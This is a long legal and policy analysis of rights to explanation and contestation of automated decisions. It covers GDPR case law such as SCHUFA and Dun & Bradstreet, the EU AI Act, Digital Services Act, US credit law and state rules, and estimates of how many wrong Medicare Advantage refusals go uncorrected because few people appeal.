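In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure whether evidence matters more than explanation. Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, and recorded whether the challengers in each one got access to evidence such as the inputs, the outputs or the system's logic, and whether they succeeded.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
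|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 93% of challengers with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 in 11 of those without it. The quality of the deployer's explanation made almost no difference. About 94% of challengers with access to evidence succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

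The way Stewart selected cases makes these numbers less conclusive. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' published actions, journalism and campaigners' lists. From the regulators' actions, Stewart took consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. Settlements of that size and formal findings also counted as successes, so investigations that came to nothing were unlikely to enter the sample this way. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, so this selection raises the success rate for cases with access.

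In some cases in the sample, the success was gaining access to information. An Italian dispute about teachers' transfers counts as a success because it led to the disclosure of the source code, and a freedom of information case counts because it ended with the release of documents. Other successes had little to do with evidence about an algorithm. One was the action against Bank of America over double-charged fees and withheld rewards. In another, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected, on a procedural point, the country's system for profiling unemployed people.

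The coding could also have created part of the pattern. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Weak cases were therefore more likely to end up in the group without access. Stewart was the only coder, recoded 50 cases two weeks later, and made the same decision about access in 47 of them. Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have classified the cases differently.

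The 11 cases without access are a particularly weak basis for a percentage. Stewart lists 14 resolved cases as having no access, but in the text treats three of them as cases in which access was not enough. Of the remaining 11, three were brought by Uber or Lyft drivers and failed because the drivers' contracts required private arbitration, an obstacle that seeing the algorithm would not have removed. Two more were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took no action. The one success came when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

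Stewart acknowledges that the association "almost certainly reflects selection effects" and bases the case for access on fairness. The sample also contains only people who objected, and most of them had help from a lawyer, a union or a government agency. It can't show what would happen if the patient with the $200 claim received her insurer's records. Aisha's mortgage illustrates the better argument for access, a simple one that doesn't depend on a success rate.

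### Seeing the inputs and testing the system

Most people with American health insurance can already ask for the evidence in their claim file, which may include case notes, internal messages and recordings of phone calls. Some patients got denials overturned after obtaining recordings of calls in which the insurer's staff had introduced errors, according to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, a free tool that drafts the request. Explanations of those denials would probably have repeated the errors, because the staff writing them would have relied on the same files.

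These are anecdotes, and few patients seem to use their right to request a claim file. *Health Insurance Claim Denied?* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2023) quotes a health lawyer as saying that "most people have no idea how to get it". The file can also take 30 days to arrive, so for a small bill, asking for it may be more trouble than the appeal is worth.

All three 2026 papers propose going further and letting people test the system with changed inputs. Stewart would give someone 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access, and then up to 50 tests on the version of the system that made the decision. In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 on an employer's screening system that requires 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. It might reply that recent training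 matters for the job, so the test alone does not settle the dispute.

Freiesleben and colleagues would combine such tests with a right to see the inputs and to submit new evidence. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, for example, the student could submit earlier drafts. This would catch errors that testing could not reveal, because the system never had the relevant facts.

Deployers can reasonably object that someone who could run unlimited tests might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, and that a fraudster could learn how to avoid detection. Stewart's limit of 50 tests and the proposal that licensed representatives test fraud systems are responses to these objections. Deployers' motives are another difficulty. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the deployer wants to get the decision right, so good evidence will persuade it, whereas Huang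 and Grote assume that its interests may conflict with the applicant's. Their assumption seems safer for an insurer that keeps the money when a patient gives up.

Testing also demands a lot of the person. Maria had to suspect that her graduation year mattered before she could test it. Huang and Grote compare her position to that of a patient who sees a doctor about a headache and doesn't know which parts of her daily life are relevant. They suggest providing case workers to help people choose their tests. Stewart proposes that the deployer run a standard set of tests for anyone who asks, at least in fields such as credit, housing and employment.

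People seem to want this kind of help. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking each to imagine that an algorithm designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged the home as an illegal holiday rental. Participants wanted to talk to officials about what the information meant, to get support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. The city had not put the system into use, so the answers describe what people expected to need, not what helped them.

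In the model, when a decision is wrong, evidence makes a person think a challenge is more likely to succeed, but collecting it takes extra work. Evidence is therefore most useful to people who have already decided to challenge the decision. Stewart expects few people to use the new right, noting that about 4% of American consumers with credit dispute something in their credit reports each year and that only two to five people in 1,000 ask for their data under the GDPR. Stewart offers these figures to reassure deployers about the expense, but if so few people use the right, most wrong decisions would probably go untested.

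### Appeals drafted by AI

Artificial intelligence could make objecting easier for people who would never run a test or ask for a file. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes how patients can now use it to write appeals against insurers that use AI to refuse care. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that insists on an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overruled such a demand, the AI could reuse the reasoning from that ruling, which few patients would find by themselves, in the new appeal.

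An appeal tool can be cheap enough to make even a small claim worth appealing. GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step* offers a free summary of a denial letter, a set of appeal documents for $5 and a fuller service for $20. The patient with the $200 claim will appeal only if the total cost is below $80. If she pays $20, her own time must cost less than $60, so the tool has to cut the work from three hours to under two. If she pays $5, it has to save her just over half an hour.

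Whether the tool can do so depends on how she would spend the three hours. If she would spend half of them writing the letter, the tool could easily save enough. If most of the time goes on phone calls, as it did for Sally, or on getting records from a doctor, a well-written letter changes little. It also doesn't make the insurer answer sooner or stop a doctor's office from demanding payment.

The free summary may do more than the drafting to encourage appeals. The sample on the company's website turns an insurer's formal notice into "You can appeal" and gives the 180-day deadline. For a patient who was only half sure of her right to appeal, that could raise her estimate of her chance of winning from 40% to 80%. An appeal would then seem worth $160, and she would go ahead even if the tool saved her no time. But she would first have to look for help, and people who think they have no right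 to appeal may not look.

No one has yet measured well whether these tools lead to more appeals or more successful ones. The latest federal counts of insurance appeals cover 2024, so they can't show the effect of tools on sale in 2026. Users' success rates would not settle the question either, because people who seek out such a tool may be more determined or have better cases than those who don't. If the tools bring in many weak appeals, insurers might also reject more appeals or leave the first reply to software, which would lower the 80% chance that made the patient's appeal worthwhile. A regulator could measure the effect on patients by having insurers attach a ready-made appeal to a random half of their denial letters and comparing how many people in each half appeal and win.

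## What sets off a right to an explanation in current law

The trigger of a legal duty is the event that creates it. If a law required insurers to attach an appeal form to every denial letter, the trigger would be the denial, whether or not the patient complained. Under many explanation rights, the trigger is a request, so the deployer doesn't have to do anything until somebody asks. The choice of trigger largely determines whether a law can help people who don't know that they may ask or appeal.

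Under some laws, the decision triggers the right, so a deployer that refuses someone must write to them. Under others, the person must request an explanation, so they need to know there is something to ask about. Where the law requires an objection, the person must also dispute the result. Some rules, such as bans on certain kinds of decision and duties to describe a system when collecting someone's data, are not triggered by a particular decision.

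| Trigger | Provision | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation describes its automated decision-making when it obtains someone's data | In force |
| None | GDPR, Article 22(1) | The organisation may not make solely automated decisions with serious effects, apart from three exceptions | In force, amendment pending |
| Decision | EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The platform gives reasons for restricting a post or account | In force |
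| Decision | EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform gives a worker written reasons for suspending an account or refusing pay | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Decision | EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it is using a high-risk AI system on them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Decision | US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The lender discloses the credit score it used and the main factors behind it | In force |
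| Decision | Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | The deployer describes an adverse decision and the technology's role in it | From 1 January 2027 |
| Decision or request, as the lender chooses | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender gives its reasons, or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them | In force |
| Request | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation explains how it used the person's data to reach the result | In force |
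| Request | EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026, probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
| Request | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender explains an automated credit assessment and reviews it | Since 20 November 2026 |
| Request | California's privacy regulations | The business explains the system's logic and the outcome | From 1 January 2027 |
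| Objection | GDPR, Article 22(3) | The organisation provides human intervention and lets the person contest the decision | In force |
| Objection | EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform reconsiders, and not solely by automated means | In force |
| Decision, then objection | UK GDPR, Article 22C | The organisation gives information about the decision, then human intervention if the person seeks it | In force |

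### What the GDPR promises, and when

The GDPR puts these duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. This is usually the deployer, but a credit agency such as SCHUFA is a controller too. Article 13 requires a controller to tell people about its automated decision-making when it collects data from them. Article 14 applies when the data came from somewhere else, and generally allows up to a month. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information at any time. All three articles require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an account of the likely consequences.

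Information people receive before a decision can only describe the system in general. A lender might state in its privacy notice that it scores applicants on their payment history, but it can't explain there why SCHUFA scored OQ at 85.96%. She could get that explanation only by asking afterwards, and for years it was unclear whether the law entitled her to it.

Doubt arose over whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation because its articles never mention an explanation of an individual decision. Article 22(3) gives people subject to a solely automated decision the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Only recital 71, part of the law's preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

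Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the binding text required only a general account of how a system works. Selbst and Powles disagreed the same year, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if a person can use it, for example to contest a decision, and that a general account is little use for that.

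The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy enough. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach that result.

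Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy this duty, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and as Huang and Grote pointed out, an agency can choose a true one that doesn't reveal its mistake. The court's emphasis on contesting the decision gives applicants some basis for demanding a more useful explanation.

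Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a controller making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake. The judgment rules out the kind of blanket refusal that SCHUFA gave OQ in 2018, although an applicant may still wait a long time for an authority to decide.

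The ruling settled most of the argument about what an explanation must contain, but it did not change what triggers the right to one. CK had to ask for an explanation. Hamburg's fine against a financial company also depended on requests, because the company had failed to adequately answer rejected customers who asked for reasons. Since the Federal Court of Justice's ruling of October 2026, a German applicant has a right to an explanation only after being refused and asking for one.

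Articles 13 to 15 guarantee information about the logic for decisions covered by Article 22, but the phrase "at least in those cases" leaves open whether anyone else is entitled to it. A controller that keeps a decision outside Article 22 can therefore argue that it owes no explanation of the logic.

### A click on "confirm"

Two hypothetical loan applicants, Anna and Ben, get the same score from the same lender. The software refuses Anna without any human involvement. For Ben it displays "refuse", and an employee clicks "confirm" a few seconds later. Anna can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) and human intervention under Article 22(3). The lender can tell Ben that he has neither right, because a person made his decision and Article 22 therefore does not apply.

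European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An organisation whose staff routinely apply automated results without influencing them is still making solely automated decisions. Ben has a good case under this test if he can find out how the employee handled his file.

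Courts have sometimes examined whether human review of an automated decision was meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as solely automated. Uber had to provide the evidence of meaningful review, which matters because drivers can't see how a company reviews their cases.

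Other legislators have written a test for human involvement into the law. California's regulations require the human to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A British minister can also make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

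These tests are hard to apply to TeamBank's employee. The employee presumably had the authority to approve OQ's loan, but it is doubtful that anyone can analyse a score whose basis is secret. The review might pass if the employee also weighed OQ's payslips and bank statements, but it should fail if the employee only checked the score against a risk class.

An employer can satisfy part of each test on paper by training staff and giving them a button to overrule the system. Polish counsellors had such a button and almost never used it. A court would find human involvement if it looked only at their formal authority, but might not if it asked whether they influenced the results. Acceptance rates are useful evidence but can't settle a case on their own.

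### How far the SCHUFA ruling closes the gap

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of the score, which SCHUFA's software performed with no human involvement. It therefore avoided the question of whether TeamBank's employee had reviewed the score properly. The decision also had to have a serious effect on the applicant, and the CJEU held that it did because the German court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

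The court pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation and the bank would be unable to give one. It also confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

This helps Ben most if his score came from an agency and the lender relied on it heavily. The court did not say how heavy the reliance must be. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants below a certain score seems to draw strongly on it. If the lender refuses 60% of them and also checks income and savings, that is much less certain. Ben would have no way of knowing the lender's refusal rate.

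The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it does not directly decide cases where a lender calculates its own scores. The reasoning should extend to those cases, because otherwise a lender could avoid Article 22 by bringing the calculation in-house and adding a token human approval. But the court's concern about an applicant caught between two companies is weaker when only one company is involved.

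The ruling also places the duty on the agency, so the explanation covers the score and may not cover what the bank did with it. SCHUFA could explain OQ's score, but TeamBank chose to treat that score as too risky. Someone who thinks the bank's threshold is unreasonable would still need an explanation from the bank.

For consumer loans, a newer law mostly avoids the problem. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing, even if a person signs off on the result. The lender must tell rejected applicants without delay that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment. Applicants can then comment on the assessment, have the lender review it and get an explanation, but only if they request one.

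### Who must act under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also omits the word "solely". Under Article 86, a deployer has a duty to explain when it makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, so Ben would qualify as readily as Anna. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

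Article 86 applies to the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, education, public benefits, credit scoring, policing and migration, but not to the critical infrastructure systems on that list. It also excludes cases in which other EU law already provides the same right, so a borrower may often have to use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive instead. The right is likely to matter most outside consumer credit, when a human makes a decision with a system's help, such as refusing someone a job interview.

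The Act's right to an explanation may still not cover two kinds of case. The first involves tools like Poland's profiling tool, which followed scoring rules that officials had written. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules defined by people, so such a tool might not count as AI. The second involves scores bought from another company. A deployer is an organisation "using an AI system under its authority". A bank could argue that it used only the score and that SCHUFA used the system, while SCHUFA could argue that the bank made the decision. A court would have good reason to reject these arguments, since accepting them would recreate the gap that the CJEU closed in 2023, but the Act's wording does not rule them out.

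The duty in Article 26(11) arises earlier. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people, without being asked, that they are subject to the system. The notice need not explain anything, but it could make someone aware of a decision to ask about under Article 86. The duty again falls on the deployer, not on the company that built the system.

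The two articles have different start dates. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 26 is in Section 3, so deployers of these systems don't have to send the notices required by Article 26(11) until then. The amendments themselves became law on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

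The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so Article 86 appears to have applied since then. Arguably it already works, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and anybody can read the list.

The stronger argument is that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. It covers only a "high-risk AI system", and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is Article 6(2), which is in the postponed Section 1. Being listed in Annex III is not enough, because Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. Until Article 6 applies to Annex III systems, a deployer can't tell which of them are legally high-risk. The better reading is therefore that Article 86 has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, although only a court could settle this.

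Even then, Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. An employer that keeps using an older recruitment tool unchanged might therefore owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86 for years.

### Reasons that arrive with the decision

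The Digital Services Act is the clearest example of a law in which the decision itself triggers the right to an explanation. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, reduces its reach, stops it earning money or suspends an account must give the user a specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the user allegedly broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform must provide it by the date the restriction takes effect, whether or not a human reviewer was involved.

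The duty covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers content illegal or against its terms. If a ranking algorithm shows someone's videos to fewer people because it predicts that viewers will scroll past, the creator gets no statement, although the loss of income may be just as large. The platform also doesn't have to give a statement to users whose contact details it does not have, or to those spreading deceptive commercial content in bulk. Platforms can't decide complaints under Article 20 solely by automated means, but this guarantee of human involvement applies only to users who object.

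The Platform Work Directive uses a similar design for people who find work through apps. When an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend a worker's account or refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. For other, less serious automated decisions, such as how the app allocates jobs, workers have to ask for an explanation. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

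### The American lender's choice

American credit law lets the lender decide whether refused applicants get an explanation automatically or only on request. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can either state its specific reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must answer within 30 days of her request.

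Suppose an applicant completes her form on 1 March. The lender could write to her with its decision on 31 March, she could ask for reasons on 30 May, and the lender could reply on 29 June. She would have waited 120 days for reasons that another lender might have included in its first letter. Both lenders would have complied with the law, even if she had never asked for the reasons and so never received them.

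American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, however they deliver them. A lender can't just tell her that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. This applies whether software or a loan officer refused her, so a lender can't avoid the requirement by having an employee click to confirm the software's decision.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, reduces the effect of the lender's choice. If a lender refuses someone because of information in a credit report, using a credit score in the decision, it must send her the score and the main factors that lowered it. It must also name the agency that supplied the report and tell her how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. An American in OQ's position would have learned the main factors behind her score without asking or going to court.

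These factors explain the score, whereas Regulation B covers the lender's own reasons for its decision. An applicant might be told automatically that high card balances lowered her score, but have to ask to find out that the lender refused her because she had changed jobs too recently.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain's 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The old rule banned solely automated decisions with serious effects, apart from the usual three exceptions. The new articles generally permit these decisions, with tighter limits where an organisation uses sensitive data such as health records, but Article 22C requires safeguards for all of them. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

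The duty to provide information does not depend on an objection, which is an improvement for people who would never have asked. But "information about decisions" need not include reasons. A letter stating that software made the decision might be enough, leaving the person to request the logic separately. British courts also don't have to follow the CJEU's SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet rulings, because both came after Britain left the EU's legal system. An applicant refused through a British credit agency may have to argue again the points those rulings decided.

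California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. These rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. A business must describe its system before using it on someone, and must explain the logic and the outcome if that person asks. People can also opt out of automated decisions, unless the business instead lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

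These rights apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so in California too they would depend on whether Ben's click passed the three-part test of human involvement described above. Many bank loans fall outside the regulations because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial law already covers.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required deployers of high-risk AI to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

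Under Colorado's replacement law, the decision still triggers the duty to explain. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person gets further details, a correction or a human review only by asking. Colorado's law covers technology that materially influences a decision, whereas California's covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces the human. A Colorado employer whose staff approve a system's rejections is therefore more likely to owe an explanation than a California employer that does the same.

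### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU is also considering a change to Article 22. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, so the current Article 22 still applies.

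The Commission wants to change two things. Article 22 currently gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, with three exceptions. The Commission's version drops that phrase and states when an organisation may make such decisions. This would change less in practice than it seems to, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it. But it would remove the only phrase that describes the protection as belonging to the individual.

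The other change concerns decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Data protection authorities have read the word strictly, so a lender that could have used a loan officer may struggle to show that it needed to automate. The Commission would allow automation "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An online lender could then reject applications by software alone even if it had staff to read them.

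The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again included an amendment, in a different form. This draft restores the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions and repeats the rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest. But its recital 38 keeps the Commission's main point, that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

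Governments revised the package again before agreeing to it, so the June draft indicates the Council's position but is not its final wording. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports late changes on trade secrets and on a review of the burden for small companies. Neither concerns Article 22, but the October wording could still differ from June's.

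If the June wording became law, more lenders could lawfully decide by software alone, and their customers would keep the right to object afterwards. Lenders would need a human less often to make a refusal lawful, but they would still have a reason to add one, because a decision outside Article 22 carries no duty to provide human intervention. The June wording does not define how much human involvement puts a decision outside the article, so Ben's lender would still benefit from the click, as it does now.

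The package would also affect the GDPR's explanation right, because a person has to make a request to use it. The Commission proposes letting an organisation refuse an access request from someone who "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected applicant who wants an explanation to help them fight for the loan might be accused of such abuse. The June draft instead requires evidence of an "abusive intention", such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. One of its recitals also mentions requests meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a lender might try to use against a customer who is suing it.

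Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's October position still makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. The June draft leaves the general notices under Article 13 largely unchanged for automated decisions. It would excuse some small, low-risk businesses from sending them, but not businesses that make decisions covered by Article 22.

Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament has voted.

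## How much decision-making a right triggered by objection leaves uncovered

If EU law lets more lenders decide by software alone, more of their customers will have to rely on objecting afterwards. The argument that this protects too few people has four premises:

1. A right that starts with an objection corrects nothing unless somebody objects.
2. Few people object.
3. Many of the decisions that nobody objects to are wrong.
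4. Correcting one person's decision leaves similar mistakes in place.

If all four are true, such a right corrects only a small share of wrong decisions. Extending it to more kinds of decision would then help less than it seems to. The updated Convention 108, a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results affect them, whether or not a human took part. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes this as more generous than the GDPR, but people still have to ask for the reasoning.

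### Objections when the stakes are high

A low appeal rate might only mean that people save their effort for decisions that matter.

People appeal more when they have more to lose, but most still don't, even when they are recovering from serious illness. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that in June 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. About a third of patients appealed when insurers refused long-term acute care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, written for the American Medical Association.

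### What Medicare Advantage appeals corrected

Suppose that every refusal an insurer reversed on appeal was wrong, and every refusal it upheld was right. Then

coverage = reversed refusals ÷ (reversed refusals + wrong refusals that nobody appealed)

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Based on KFF's rates, about 471,500 of those refusals (11.5%) were appealed, and about 380,500 of the appealed refusals (80.7%) were reversed. The other 3.63 million refusals were not appealed. If 10% of those were wrong, about 363,000 wrong refusals went uncorrected, and appeals corrected about 51% of all wrong refusals. If 40% were wrong, about 1.45 million went uncorrected, and appeals corrected about 21%.

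Both results may be too high because some reversals followed new documents and did not correct a mistake. The last column of this table shows the results if only half of the reversals corrected a mistake.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Coverage if every reversal corrected a mistake | Coverage if half of them did |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 72% |
| 10% | 51% | 34% |
| 40% | 21% | 12% |

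### Why appealed cases are a poor sample

Patients are more likely to appeal when they have strong evidence or a helpful doctor, so the 80.7% reversal rate probably overstates how many of the other refusals insurers would reverse. A defender of appeal rights can therefore argue that most bad refusals get appealed and that most of the rest are sound.

Some of the inspector general's figures fit this argument. For skilled nursing facilities, 18% of refusals led to an appeal, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. For the two more intensive kinds of care, about a third of patients appealed, and insurers reversed only 36% and 43%. Weaker cases may come in as more people appeal, but insurers may also have had better grounds for refusing the more intensive care.

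Other reasons for not appealing have little to do with the strength of a case. A patient who doesn't know she can appeal may have evidence as good as that of a patient who does.

Appeal figures alone are therefore compatible with a very wide range of possible error rates. In 2024, insurers reversed about 9.3% of all their refusals on appeal and upheld about 2.2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. If everyone had appealed, insurers could have reversed anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8% of refusals.

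Appeal and overturn rates can be a misleading guide to how many people were wrongly refused. Two imaginary benefits agencies each refuse 100,000 claims a year, receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 800 refusals. Both publish a 1% appeal rate and an 80% overturn rate, but one wrongly refused 2,000 people and the other 40,000.

The more accurate agency's letters show the income figures it used, so 800 of the 2,000 people spot the mistake and appeal. The other agency's letters say only that the claimant doesn't qualify, and 800 of the 40,000 appeal. Coverage is 40% at the first agency and 2% at the second. If the less accurate agency sent clearer letters, it would receive more appeals and might appear to have become even less accurate.

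### A random sample of refusals

Telling the agencies apart would require checking refusals that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its staff drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts then compared 247 refusals of prior authorisation with Medicare's coverage rules, joined by doctors where a case needed medical judgement.

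An estimated 13.3% of the refused requests met the rules. Insurers had refused and then approved 2.8% within three months, mostly after appeals. Coverage was therefore about

2.8 ÷ 13.3 = 21%

In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that somebody appealed. The appeals process still had low coverage because most people with a good case didn't appeal.

The 21% is imprecise because the sample was small. Even if the 13.3% is exactly right, the margin of error on the 2.8% means coverage could be from about 11% to 43%. The standard for a wrong refusal is also disputable, because insurers are allowed to use some clinical criteria of their own and the government had not clearly said which. For example, one insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer allowed one such device every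 five years, but the relevant Medicare rule had no such limit.

These results support a modest version of the premise that many unchallenged decisions are wrong. About 11% of the refusals that nobody appealed seem to have been wrong, which is much closer to the 10% scenario than to the 40% one. That still came to nearly 1,300 uncorrected mistakes in one week.

The same sample gives some support to the assumption that only half of reversals correct a mistake. In that sample, 2.8% of refusals were both judged wrong by the reviewers and reversed by insurers. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that about 6% of all refusals were reversed on appeal, roughly twice that share. The comparison is loose because the 2.8% covers fewer insurers and only three months of reversals.

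Insurers corrected a somewhat larger share of wrong refusals when doctors and hospitals submitted the bills after treatment. An estimated 18.1% of refusals of these bills were wrong. Insurers had corrected only about a third of those mistakes within three months, even though doctors and hospitals deal with insurers every day.

### When the possibility of a challenge is enough

A right can also protect people who never use it if it changes how the deployer behaves. A bank can't know which applicants will demand an explanation, so it has to be ready to explain any refusal. It might avoid a model that it can't explain, keep better records, or check doubtful cases before sending refusals. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that automating a decision may be questionable where the deployer can't give people enough support to contest it. A bank that followed this advice would also protect applicants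 who never complain.

A rule that courts rarely use can still have some influence. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the EU's rule on automated decisions before the GDPR was hardly ever applied, but credits the GDPR's version with starting a discussion across disciplines about how to explain algorithmic decisions. That discussion doesn't show that lenders or employers made fewer mistakes.

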